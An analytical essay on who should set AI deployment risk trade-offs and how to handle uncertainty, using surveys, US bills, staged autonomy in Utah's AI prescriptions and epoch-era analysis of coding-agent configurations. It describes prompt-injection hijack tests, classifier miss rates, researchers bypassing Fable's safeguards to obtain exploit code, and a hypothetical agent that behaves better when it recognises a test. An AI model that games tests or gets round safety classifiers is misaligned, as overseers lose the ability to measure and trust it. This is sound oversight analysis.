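Surveys give some idea of what the public wants. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (2025), in *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, found that 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, mention a poll for their newsletter, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Like the seven-country survey in which people leaned towards safety proposals, these polls don't measure how much capability people would give up for safety, so a developer cannot use them to choose between D and E.

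The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, has used a survey that gives exchange rates between benefits and risks. *Incorporating Patient-Preference Evidence into Regulatory Decision Making* (Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2015) describes the survey, a discrete choice experiment in which 540 American adults with obesity chose between imaginary weight-loss devices. The devices differed in the amount and duration of weight loss, the side effects and the risk of death. The researchers used the answers to build a tool that calculates the smallest benefit patients would accept for a given risk. A risk-tolerant patient would require a loss of about 10% of body weight for five years to accept a 0.01% risk of death.

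In January 2015 the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that blocks a nerve between the brain and the stomach. In its main trial, patients were supposed to lose at least 10 percentage points more of their excess weight than the control group, but the difference was only 8.5 points. The FDA took the survey into account because it showed that some patients would accept the device's risks for the weight loss it offered.

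The agency could rely on the more risk-tolerant patients because nobody else has to have the implant. A similar survey could help a developer decide how often it is acceptable for a coding agent to damage its user's files. It would be poor evidence of how often it is acceptable for the agent to leak other people's data, because users cannot consent on those people's behalf.

In 2003 the British government set up the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management to recommend what to do with the country's nuclear waste, which poses a risk that people cannot individually decline. Morton, Airoldi and Phillips (2009), in *Nuclear Risk Management on Stage*, describe the committee's method, which two of them helped to run. The committee shortlisted 14 options and compared them on 11 main criteria, including safety over different periods, cost and the burden on future generations. Specialists scored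 how well each option would perform on a scale from 1 to 9. The committee's members, not the specialists, decided how much each criterion mattered, after consulting the public. Deep burial came out ahead of long-term storage under a wide range of weights, and in 2006 the committee recommended it, with secure storage in the meantime.

Different people supplied the scores and the weights, so a critic had to say whether the scores or the weights were wrong. AI developers usually supply both. Anthropic, for example, measured auto mode's error rates and decided which trade-off between them to accept. An outside evaluator could measure the rates and publish the whole frontier of trade-offs, and a panel including people at risk from data leaks could then choose one.

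The separation is never complete, because a specialist who scores how safe an option will be in thousands of years has to decide which future harms to count. A sound national ranking also didn't guarantee local consent. The committee had recommended that communities volunteer to host the site. In January 2013, Cumbria County Council voted to withdraw from the search, although two district councils in the area wanted to continue.

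### Who would decide under the US proposals?

In the United States, three bills, none of them law, would move some decisions from AI developers to the federal government. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but that the bills divide the work differently. The White House accord on AI, which six companies have signed, leaves most of that work to the companies.

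| Proposal | Who sets the safety standard | Who tests the models | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal standard | Independent verification organisations | The government |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, through licences | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
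| White House accord | Each company | An internal team and an auditor that the company hires | No outside body, under the published commitments |

The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would constrain deployment configurations the most. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast capabilities grow. The center could then prohibit a configuration such as E, in which only a classifier checks the agent, no matter how useful that configuration was. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

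Liability changes the developer's own weights. Suppose a missed action does as much harm to the user as 100 false alarms, and as much harm to someone else as 1,000. A developer that counts only its user's loss should keep auto mode's second stage, because 100 is well below the limit of 780. A developer that has to pay for both losses should remove or improve the stage, because the total of 1,100 is above the limit. The regulator would not have to choose the threshold itself. Liability works less well for a catastrophe if the damages would be more than the company could pay.

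According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, the accord's signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, a month before their 31 January 2027 deadline for having minimum internal standards in place. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date. The controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which specifies an attribute but no acceptable level. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

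The auditors could improve what the nuclear waste committee called scoring, but the companies would still control the weighting. Even the scoring may not be fully independent if the company chooses and pays the auditor.

### Developers, governments or the public?

Developers know the most about how their systems fail, and they can act quickly. Anthropic replaced Fable's biology classifier within two months of the model's release, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. A developer can also offer different configurations to different customers, while a law usually sets one minimum for everyone.

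The objection is that developers profit from capability and don't bear most of the harm to outsiders. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports and other organisations in a letter to the Senate arguing that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Senator Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cites the failure to regulate social media and wants independent monitors inside every AI company. Even a developer with a reputation for caution may favour lenient rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a leaked draft law Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. These are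 the views of campaigners, a politician and a commentator, but the conflict of interest they describe would exist even if everyone acted in good faith.

A government can represent people who neither buy nor use the system. It can also bind all developers, so a careful company does not lose customers to a careless one. The SAFE AI Act would set minimum protections and let states adopt stronger ones, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

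But regulators have distorted incentives too. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster is like Lehner and Yeo's clinic, because everyone will notice the error, while few people will notice if a refusal delays a medical discovery. The FDA's patient survey was partly a response to this problem. It gave officials evidence about what patients themselves considered worth the risk.

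That is also the best argument for asking the public directly. The obesity study shows that ordinary people can answer questions about specific risks and benefits, though the answers become unreliable when the probabilities are tiny, as they are for AI catastrophes. A majority can also accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority. A representative panel that hears evidence, as the nuclear waste committee did, can notice this more easily than poll respondents can.

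Different parties can set different weights. Users can already edit auto mode's rules to decide how much risk to accept for their own projects, and there is little reason to take that choice away. But data sent to outside services may belong to someone else, so a regulator could set a minimum for the rules on sending it and leave the rest to users and their employers.

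## How is uncertainty represented?

Whoever sets the weights and limits has to apply them to estimates. The comparison of coding agents has so far treated D's rate of 5 serious harms per 10,000 tasks as known, but a real company would have to estimate it. The estimate could be wrong for four reasons, and more testing helps mainly with the first.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | Suitable form |
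|---|---|---|
| Small samples | A test covers only 52 dangerous actions | An interval around the measured rate |
| Tests unlike real use | The model behaves better when it recognises a test | A probability distribution for the rate in real use |
| Disagreement about rare disasters | Experts differ on how much AI helps criminals | The range of the experts' estimates |
| Unknown threats | A new kind of attack defeats every classifier | Scenarios |

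### What a small sample leaves open

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that, over many tests, captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The width of the interval depends heavily on the size of the test. One example is auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a classifier replaces most human approval.

| March test of auto mode | Errors | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
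| Harmless actions blocked | 40 of 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 57 of 1,000 | 5.7% | 4.4–7.3% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 9 of 52 | 17% | 9–30% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages Anthropic published. Nine is only the closest whole number to 17% of 52, and no whole number out of 52 gives the first stage's 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

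The test measured the false alarm rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but its results are consistent with a classifier that misses anywhere from one in 11 overeager actions to nearly one in three. Anthropic explains that the sample of these actions is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it. A better-behaved model would produce fewer such actions, which would make the classifier's miss rate harder to measure. Halving the width of the interval for that rate would take about four times as many actions, or roughly 200.

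A test with no failures also leaves room for some. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack an agent in auto mode, and none succeeded. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate of 3/720, or about 0.4%. But according to Anthropic, the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. If all ten attempts at a scenario end the same way, the effective sample size is 72 and the bound is 3/72, or about 4%.

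The truth is probably somewhere in between. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + 9ρ, where ρ measures how alike the ten attempts at one scenario are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). At ρ = 0.3, the 720 attempts are worth about 195 independent ones, and the bound is 1.5%. ρ can't be estimated from a test in which every attack fails. But in the same evaluation, 42 of 720 attacks (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's Codex in its comparable mode, and the spread of those successes across scenarios would give some indication of ρ, at least for that product. The attempts at a scenario are very alike if the 42 successes came from five scenarios, and close to independent if they came from 42 different ones.

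The result is also weak evidence that auto mode added any protection. Without auto mode, the measured success rate was 0.09%, and at that rate a model would withstand all of 720 independent attempts about half the time.

### When the test differs from real use

All these intervals are reliable only if future cases resemble the tested ones. Published tests of auto mode's miss rate suggest that results can change greatly when the cases do. The rate was 7% on Apollo Research's attacks, 11% on the commands planted in front of paid testers, 17% on Anthropic's overeager actions and 81% on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous maintenance requests. Differences between versions of auto mode may explain some of this spread, but sampling error alone could not produce it.

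A test can be harder or easier than real use. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in normal work, because Apollo designed its attacks to be more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Trajectory Labs' test may have been too easy, because its attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. A real attacker can practise on the current model.

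An analyst can describe the mismatch with a factor r, so that the rate in real use is r times the rate in the test, and give r a probability distribution based on how past tests compared with later experience. If the sampling error and the mismatch are independent and not too large, their relative sizes combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

total error² = sampling error² + mismatch²

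If the sampling error is 30% of the estimate and the mismatch is 40%, the total is 50%. Running four times as many tests halves the sampling error to 15%, but the total falls only to 43%. Beyond a certain point, the company would learn more by making the test more realistic than by making it longer.

A more difficult case is a model that can tell when someone is testing it. Such a model might hide a dangerous ability or behave unusually well. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent does this, and that its harm rate would then be 20 per 10,000 tasks in real use instead of the 5 it measured. The expected rate is

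0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8

The distribution has two separate peaks and the average of 8 is at neither, so no interval around 5 would convey it well. Repeating the test would leave the 20% unchanged, because an honest agent and one that recognises tests would both continue to cause 5 harms. The company would need evidence that would differ between the two, such as logs from real work or a test that the agent cannot distinguish from real work.

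### From points to clouds

*Monte Carlo simulation* combines many uncertain inputs. A computer draws a value for each input from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. For configuration D, in which a classifier checks actions and a human approves the plan, the inputs could include how often the agent attempts something harmful, how often the classifier misses it, and how often the human misses it as well. Each run adds one point to the plot of tasks and harms, so D appears as a cloud of points rather than a single point.

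Ross and colleagues did this for SpaceTug, the vehicle for moving satellites between orbits. They picked six representative designs and varied all the uncertain parameters of their model over wide but reasonable ranges. Simulating the whole tradespace could have produced many orders of magnitude more data, so they simulated only these six. However, shortlisting designs this way may exclude one that looks mediocre as a single point but has a small, dependable cloud.

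In a simpler analysis that needed no simulation, Ross and colleagues drew lines between designs that differed only in fuel load. For heavily loaded vehicles, a slightly wrong assumption about the engine or the fuel could raise the cost drastically. For lightly loaded vehicles, the same error mostly affected usefulness, and a designer could guard against it by adding a little fuel at very low cost. A tradespace can therefore show where uncertainty matters before anyone has estimated how large it is. Ross and colleagues call their suggestions on uncertainty preliminary and do not propose a detailed procedure.

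The clouds for two configurations can overlap even when one always causes more harm than the other. Suppose C, the sandbox without network access, causes 3 harms and D causes 5, but both figures depend on the same underlying model, which could be anywhere from half to twice as error-prone as expected. C's cloud then runs from 1.5 to 6 harms and D's from 2.5 to 10. These ranges overlap, yet D causes more harm than C in every run. To rank the two, an analyst should use the same draw of the shared inputs for both and look at the difference in harms.

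### Four rules for choosing between C and D

Now suppose the company is much less sure about D than about C, because D depends on how carefully people read plans. It knows only that C causes between 2 and 4 harms per 10,000 tasks and D between 2 and 15. A simulation, with its results grouped into a few values to keep the arithmetic short, gives these invented figures:

| Serious harms per 10,000 tasks | Share of runs, C | Share of runs, D |
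|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 30% | 50% |
| 9 | 0% | 10% |
| 15 | 0% | 10% |
| **Average** | **3** | **5** |

The averages are the same as the earlier point estimates. If the company limits *expected* harm to 6, both configurations qualify and it picks D, which completes 75% of tasks, compared with 60% for C. If it requires 95% confidence that harm is at most 6, D fails because it exceeds the limit in 20% of runs. The company then picks C, which completes 1,500 fewer tasks in every 10,000. At 80% confidence, D would just pass. The company therefore needs to set a confidence level as well as a harm limit.

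Some rules use a safety margin instead of a confidence level. The European Union's Code of Practice requires one, and Ziosi and colleagues write that it must cover later improvements in the model, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that users circumvent or switch off. They find that developers often leave such margins out. A margin is easier to apply than a simulation but cruder. Lowering the limit on expected harm from 6 to 4 would exclude D, but it would also exclude a configuration that always causes between 4.5 and 5.5 harms.

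Uncertainty also matters if the company has no limit and instead puts a price λ on each harm, scoring every configuration as T − λH. Three rules are common:

- *Expected value* picks the option with the best average score.
- *Worst case* picks the option whose lowest possible score is highest.
- *Minimax regret* looks at how much the company could wish it had chosen differently. The regret of an option is the gap between its score and the best score available, given how things turned out. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

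At λ = 2.5, C's largest regret is 20, which occurs if C causes 4 harms and scores 60 − 10 = 50 when D would have caused only 2 and scored 75 − 5 = 70. D's largest regret is 17.5, which occurs if D causes 15 harms and scores 37.5 when C would have caused 2 and scored 55. Minimax regret therefore favors D, but the worst-case rule favors C because C's lowest possible score is 50, compared with 37.5 for D.

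| Rule | Picks D over C when λ is below |
|---|---:|
| Expected value | 7.5 |
| Minimax regret | 2.7 |
| Worst case | 1.4 |

Two managers who agree on every estimate and give harm the same weight (λ = 5) can still disagree, because one judges by the average and the other by the worst case.

Using expected value leaves the company exposed to errors in its estimates. Good and bad luck on individual tasks cancel out over many tasks, which is a common defense of the rule, but if D's real rate is 15, the company gets that rate on every task until it notices and changes the configuration. The worst-case rule depends entirely on the worst value in the range, which is usually the number the company knows least about. It is also little use for catastrophes, since almost any powerful system has a disastrous worst case.

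Minimax regret can change its choice between two options when a third is added, even if nobody would pick the third. Suppose that, at λ = 2.5, the company also considers a configuration that would score 70 in D's worst case and 30 in D's best case. Its largest regret is 40, so the rule rejects it. But adding it raises D's largest regret from 17.5 to 32.5 while C's stays at 20, so the rule switches from D to C.

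### Estimates from experts

For rare disasters, there may be no realistic test to run and no record to consult. Nuclear engineers handle this by working backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it (a *fault tree*) and forwards from a first failure to its possible outcomes (an *event tree*). Ziosi and colleagues describe several attempts from 2025 to adapt such methods to AI. In the most quantitative of these, Murray and colleagues proposed five steps:

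1. Choose representative scenarios of harm.
2. Break each one into a sequence of events, with a number for each event.
3. Estimate the numbers for a world without AI.
4. Use benchmark results and other indicators to estimate how AI changes them.
5. Combine the numbers into an overall estimate of risk.

Barrett and colleagues applied the approach to nine models of cybersecurity risk. Where records are sparse, analysts may have to ask experts for the numbers, a method called *expert elicitation*. Ziosi and colleagues consider its proper use and limits underexplored for frontier AI.

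One example is a criminal group that uses AI to collect email addresses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages for ransomware attacks on small businesses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without AI there would be 1,000 attacks a year, 2% of them would succeed, and each success would cost the victim $100,000. The annual loss would then be $2 million. Two experts then estimate how AI would change these numbers.

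| | Attacks per year | Success rate | Annual loss | Loss due to AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 2% | $2.0 million | – |
| First expert | 1,500 | 2.4% | $3.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Second expert | 4,000 | 4% | $16.0 million | $14.0 million |

The experts differ by a factor of less than three on each input but almost nine on the loss due to AI. The model shows that they disagree most about the number of attacks, which police records might help to settle.

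Averaging experts' answers can hide such disagreements. Suppose three experts put the annual chance of some disaster at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 270, and the first expert accounts for nearly all of it. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 2,200. The answers don't determine which average is right, and the choice changes the result about eightfold. Reporting all three estimates with the experts' reasons is more informative, because the experts may have had different disasters in mind.

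Critics say such estimates are falsely precise. Ziosi and colleagues accept that numbers are easier to compare and combine, but warn that they can hide the uncertainty behind them and mislead people, especially when used to compare risks in different fields. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to quantify, and others, such as losing control of an AI system, have no relevant history to base an estimate on. A risk may also consist of many interacting scenarios, but a single score would suggest that there is only one. Ziosi and colleagues found little research that explicitly addresses risk estimates for frontier AI, and some of the work that reports scores barely explains where they came from.

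One reply is that a risk estimate does not have to be a single number. The Code of Practice accepts probability distributions and ranges as well as verbal ratings such as "moderate". Verbal ratings can hide disagreement, because two reviewers can both call a disaster "unlikely" when one means 10% and the other 0.1%. A company that releases a model has also acted as if the risk were below some level, whether or not it wrote that level down. A written estimate lets others challenge that judgement and compare it with later events. The objection is fair against a figure like "0.37% per year" given without a range, but much weaker against "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, depending on the expert". However, a range that wide may not settle the decision.

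### Threats that nobody has estimated

Experts cannot estimate the probability of a threat that none of them has thought of, but a company can still estimate how much harm each configuration would cause if part of it failed, whatever the cause. Suppose a new kind of attack made the classifier useless. E relies on the classifier alone, so it would cause 40 harms per 10,000 tasks, the same as an agent with no checks. D would still have a human approving the plan, and with only that check it would cause 20. C has no classifier, so it would stay at 3.

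The scenario needs no probability to show that E depends on a single safeguard. If the company does want to weigh it, it can work out how likely the failure would have to be to change the decision. At λ = 5, D normally has an expected score of 50 but would score 75 − 100 = −25 with a useless classifier. C scores 45 either way. If q is the chance that the classifier fails, C is better when

50(1 − q) − 25q < 45

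which means q above about 6.7%, or one in 15. The company then only has to judge whether the failure is more or less likely than that. This is far easier than estimating q itself.

Scenarios cover only the failures someone thought to include. An analyst who asks about the classifier may forget that an agent could also escape from C's sandbox. One scenario can also follow another as attackers and technology change.

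### Buying information in stages

A company does not have to choose between C and D once and for all. It could try D on a small share of its work first. At λ = 5, committing to D now has an expected score of 50. If the company could learn D's true harm rate in advance, it would keep D at 2 or 4 harms, where D scores 65 or 55, and choose C at 9 or 15 harms, for an expected score of 45:

0.3 × 65 + 0.5 × 55 + 0.2 × 45 = 56

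The information is worth up to six points, equivalent to 600 completed tasks in every 10,000. A real trial gives imperfect information, which is worth less. The trial is worth running if the value of that information outweighs the staff time, delay and any harm involved.

*Staged autonomy* is a way to get this information while limiting harm. In the first stage, a person must approve everything the AI system proposes. The operator learns which mistakes the system would have made, and the reviewer stops them before they do damage. If the system's record is good, the operator moves to checking its work afterwards, then to checking only a sample. The first stage only works if the reviewers notice mistakes, which the testers in Anthropic's study mostly failed to do.

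### Utah's AI prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah approved an AI system that writes first prescriptions for acne under physician oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Nolla Health, the company behind it, describes the approval as the first of its kind from a US state regulator. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The system can choose only among preapproved topical treatments, and it does not handle severe acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). These limits reduce the damage from the system's mistakes at every stage.

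ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The system prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards | 8 weeks |
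| 3 | No stated limit | A physician reviews a sample, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | – |

To move up a stage, the system must agree with physicians in 95% of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. Accounts differ on the details. ABC News describes the final sample as 10% of each month's prescriptions, while ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly reviews of a sample and mentions one physician in the first stage instead of two.

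By the rule of three, if the app treats 100 patients without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit is 0.6%, which would mean 120 serious errors if the app then treated 20,000 people. An app that makes one serious error per 1,000 patients would have a 90% chance of treating its first 100 patients without any, and a 61% chance of treating its first 500 without any.

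These bounds assume that physicians recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, the true rate could be as high as about 6% even when no errors are recorded in 100 patients. Adding a second physician who independently notices half would raise the share noticed to three quarters and lower the bound to 4%, as well as protecting the patient.

The first 100 cases are also too few to show reliably whether a system meets the 95% agreement target. ASCO AI in Oncology reports the company as saying that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. By chance, a system with a true rate of exactly 96% would miss the target in the first 100 cases about 21% of the time, and one with a true rate of 92% would meet it about 18% of the time.

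In the third stage, physicians see every case with a reported side effect, so the random sample is mainly for finding errors that patients do not notice, such as treating another skin condition as acne. The sample is a weak check on rare errors, because 100 cases have about a 10% chance of including an error that occurs once in 1,000.

These bounds may be good enough for a mild skin treatment that most patients can stop using. Utah requires more evidence from Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review Legion's first 250 requests in advance and must agree with more than 98%. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree with more than 99%. If none of the 1,250 cases contains a serious error, the upper bound on the rate of such errors is 0.24%.

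The department presents these 12-month pilots as a way to gather data before the state permanently changes its laws. Patients bear some of the risk while the data are gathered. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April about an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) reports that the board strongly recommended suspending that pilot.

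Two terms in Nolla's contract with the state address this concern. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm, so the company bears more of the cost of its errors. The agreement also lets the company share data with state-vetted outside auditors for statistical validation, which makes the state less dependent on the company's own interpretation of its results.

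### How much evidence earns how much autonomy?

The same principle, often called earned or graduated autonomy, applies to AI agents in general. An operator relaxes approval requirements as an agent shows that it is reliable, and keeps them longest for actions that are risky or hard to undo. The principle doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Utah's pilots set numerical thresholds for this, but the same kind of test would work badly for the coding agent.

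To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes fewer than 6 harms per 10,000 tasks, the company would need 5,000 tasks without a single harm. If D's true rate is 5 per 10,000, it meets the standard but has only an 8% chance of passing this test. The company could instead run a longer trial that allows some harms, but if it measured exactly 5 per 10,000 tasks, it would need about 135,000 tasks to be confident that the true rate was below 6. A safer configuration would need far fewer tasks, because its rate is further from the limit.

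The rules also have to specify what happens after a failure. A system that makes a serious error in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of handling 100 cases without one. If its developer is allowed to make a small change and restart the count after each failure, the chance of a run with no serious errors within three attempts is about 75%, even if the changes achieve nothing. A regulator could require a longer run after each failure, or count the earlier cases as well unless the developer shows that it fixed the cause.

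If an operator replaces the model after 5,000 clean tasks, the old record is only partial evidence about the new model. Returning to full approval after every update would be slow, since developers now release new models every few months, but keeping the old level of autonomy would mean trusting a model with no record of its own. An operator could compromise by moving back one stage and running the new model on saved tasks from the old record, which would at least show where it fails on tasks the old model handled correctly.

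## How does the best choice change when threats change?

A good safety record can become outdated even if the operator never changes the model, because attackers learn, rivals release stronger systems and governments change the rules. Satellite designers face a slower version of this problem because their systems may stay in service for many years. They use *epoch-era analysis*, which repeats the tradespace analysis for several possible futures.

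An *epoch* is a period in which the analyst treats threats, technology and preferences as fixed. An *era* is an ordered series of epochs. Ross and Rhodes (2010), in *Scenario Building and Analysis Using Ordered Sequences of Epochs*, divide the work into four steps:

1. Find out what each stakeholder values.
2. Describe the possible epochs. Each combines a set of needs with a context, such as the available technology, funding and government policy.
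3. Arrange the epochs into eras, deciding how long each lasts and which can follow which.
4. Compare how the competing designs perform across them.

An analyst can have a computer list the epochs or pick them by hand to fit a story, such as a satellite's users switching from wanting images to wanting to track moving targets. The method doesn't need probabilities, so it can include threats whose likelihood nobody can estimate. Ross and Rhodes acknowledge that its results depend on which epochs the analyst includes. They object to the common practice of choosing a design first and then checking how sensitive it is to changed assumptions.

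### The coding agent in three epochs

The same analysis applies to the software company's six configurations, again with invented numbers. Epoch 1 is the situation so far. In epoch 2, attackers start targeting coding agents by planting hostile instructions in web pages and shared code. Harms from D, E and F quadruple, but harms from C stay the same because it has no network access. In epoch 3, attacks return to their old level and a new classifier improves D and E.

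| Configuration | Epoch 1: tasks (%), harms | Epoch 2: tasks (%), harms | Epoch 3: tasks (%), harms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: read-only assistant | 30, 1 | 30, 2 | 30, 1 |
| B: a human approves every action | 55, 12 | 55, 30 | 55, 12 |
| C: sandbox without network access | 60, 3 | 60, 3 | 60, 3 |
| D: classifier, and a human approves the plan | 75, 5 | 75, 20 | 75, 2 |
| E: classifier alone | 85, 9 | 85, 36 | 87, 4 |
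| F: no checks | 88, 40 | 88, 160 | 88, 40 |

Suppose the company still values going from 30% to 90% of tasks as much as going from 40 harms per 10,000 tasks to none. F's 160 harms are more than the company would accept, so F is ruled out in epoch 2.

| Configuration | Score, epoch 1 | Score, epoch 2 | Score, epoch 3 | Pareto trace | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.488 | 0.475 | 0.488 | 3 | 0.44 |
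| B | 0.558 | 0.333 | 0.558 | 0 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.713 | **0.713** | 0.713 | 2 | 0.21 |
| D | 0.813 | 0.625 | 0.850 | 3 | 0.09 |
| E | **0.846** | 0.508 | **0.925** | 3 | 0.20 |
| F | 0.483 | unacceptable | 0.483 | 2 | – |

The best choice changes from E to C and then back to E. The *Pareto trace* of a configuration is the number of epochs in which it is on the Pareto frontier. Ross and colleagues list it among the measures of *value robustness*, a system's ability to keep its value when contexts and needs change. C drops off the frontier in epoch 3 because the improved D completes more tasks with less harm. B is never on the frontier because C beats it in every epoch.

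Configuration D never comes first, but its largest regret (the gap between its score and the best score in the same epoch) is only about 0.09, in epoch 2. A company that had to pick one configuration for all three epochs and wanted to avoid scoring far below the best option in any of them would pick D.

### What the measures miss

Pareto trace does not measure how good a configuration is. Any configuration that is the safest in every epoch gets the highest possible trace, however few tasks it completes. A is one example, and a company with equal weights would find it close to useless. The trace can also depend on tiny differences. If D caused 3.5 harms in epoch 3 instead of 2, C would return to the frontier and its trace would rise to 3. The company would need tens of thousands of test tasks to tell those two rates apart, and at equal weights it would prefer D to C either way.

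Regret does measure how much the company loses, but it depends on the weights. With a safety weight of 0.8, D's largest regret rises to 0.29, while C's is the smallest at 0.07. A configuration can also have low regret and still break a limit. D causes 20 harms in epoch 2, so a company that allows at most 10 could not keep it, and only A and C would remain. Neither measure accounts for how long an epoch lasts or how likely it is.

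Picking the winner of each epoch has a different weakness, because it assumes that changing configuration is free. Ross and Rhodes advise analysts to define the path from one state to the next as well as the two states. Suppose each epoch lasts six months and each switch costs as much as a month's work by a perfect agent, one that scores 1. The company adds up its monthly scores and subtracts the cost of switching:

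| Plan | Attacks come second (epochs 1, 2, 3) | Attacks come first (epochs 2, 1, 3) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best configuration in each epoch | 12.90 (two switches) | 13.90 (one switch) |
| D throughout | 13.73 | 13.73 |
| E throughout | 13.68 | 13.68 |

The company does best to keep D throughout if the attacks come second, but to start with C and then move to E if they come first. The epochs are the same in both cases, which is why Ross and Rhodes insist that their order matters. They argue that ordinary scenario planning would miss this because it typically compares only the starting and ending contexts.

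The sums assume that a good month makes up for a bad one, which may be wrong if six months of leaked passwords drive customers away permanently. They also assume that the company knows what is coming, but a real company in epoch 1 doesn't know whether epoch 2 will happen.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The access rules for Anthropic's strongest models went through a similar cycle in 2026. In April, the company gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that would use it to secure software, citing the model's hacking ability. That month, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners.

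Three days later, the US government applied export controls to both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, the company suspended both models for everyone. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, after about 19 days offline.

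The government's choice of export controls suggests that officials saw the bypass as a way for foreigners to gain a strategically important capability. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no such capability. In its tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic describes the work as routine cyber defence that its classifiers block only as a precaution. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

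Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though other researchers can check the comparison with weaker models. A cautious official could still object that a small gap in the safeguards may be the start of a larger one, and that nobody could know on 12 June how far the technique would reach. Two weeks of testing reduced that uncertainty. The disagreement is partly about what a government should do while it waits for the tests.

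Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't published the size of this increase, but a hypothetical example shows why it would accept a large one. Suppose users send a million harmless coding requests a day and the new classifier wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of them, or 5,000. The suspension affected all million requests a day for 19 days, or 19 million in total. The classifier would take more than ten years to affect that many. In both cases users could turn to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the loss per request is about the same. Even if the extra false positives were 20 times as common, they would take about half a year to cause the same loss as the suspension.

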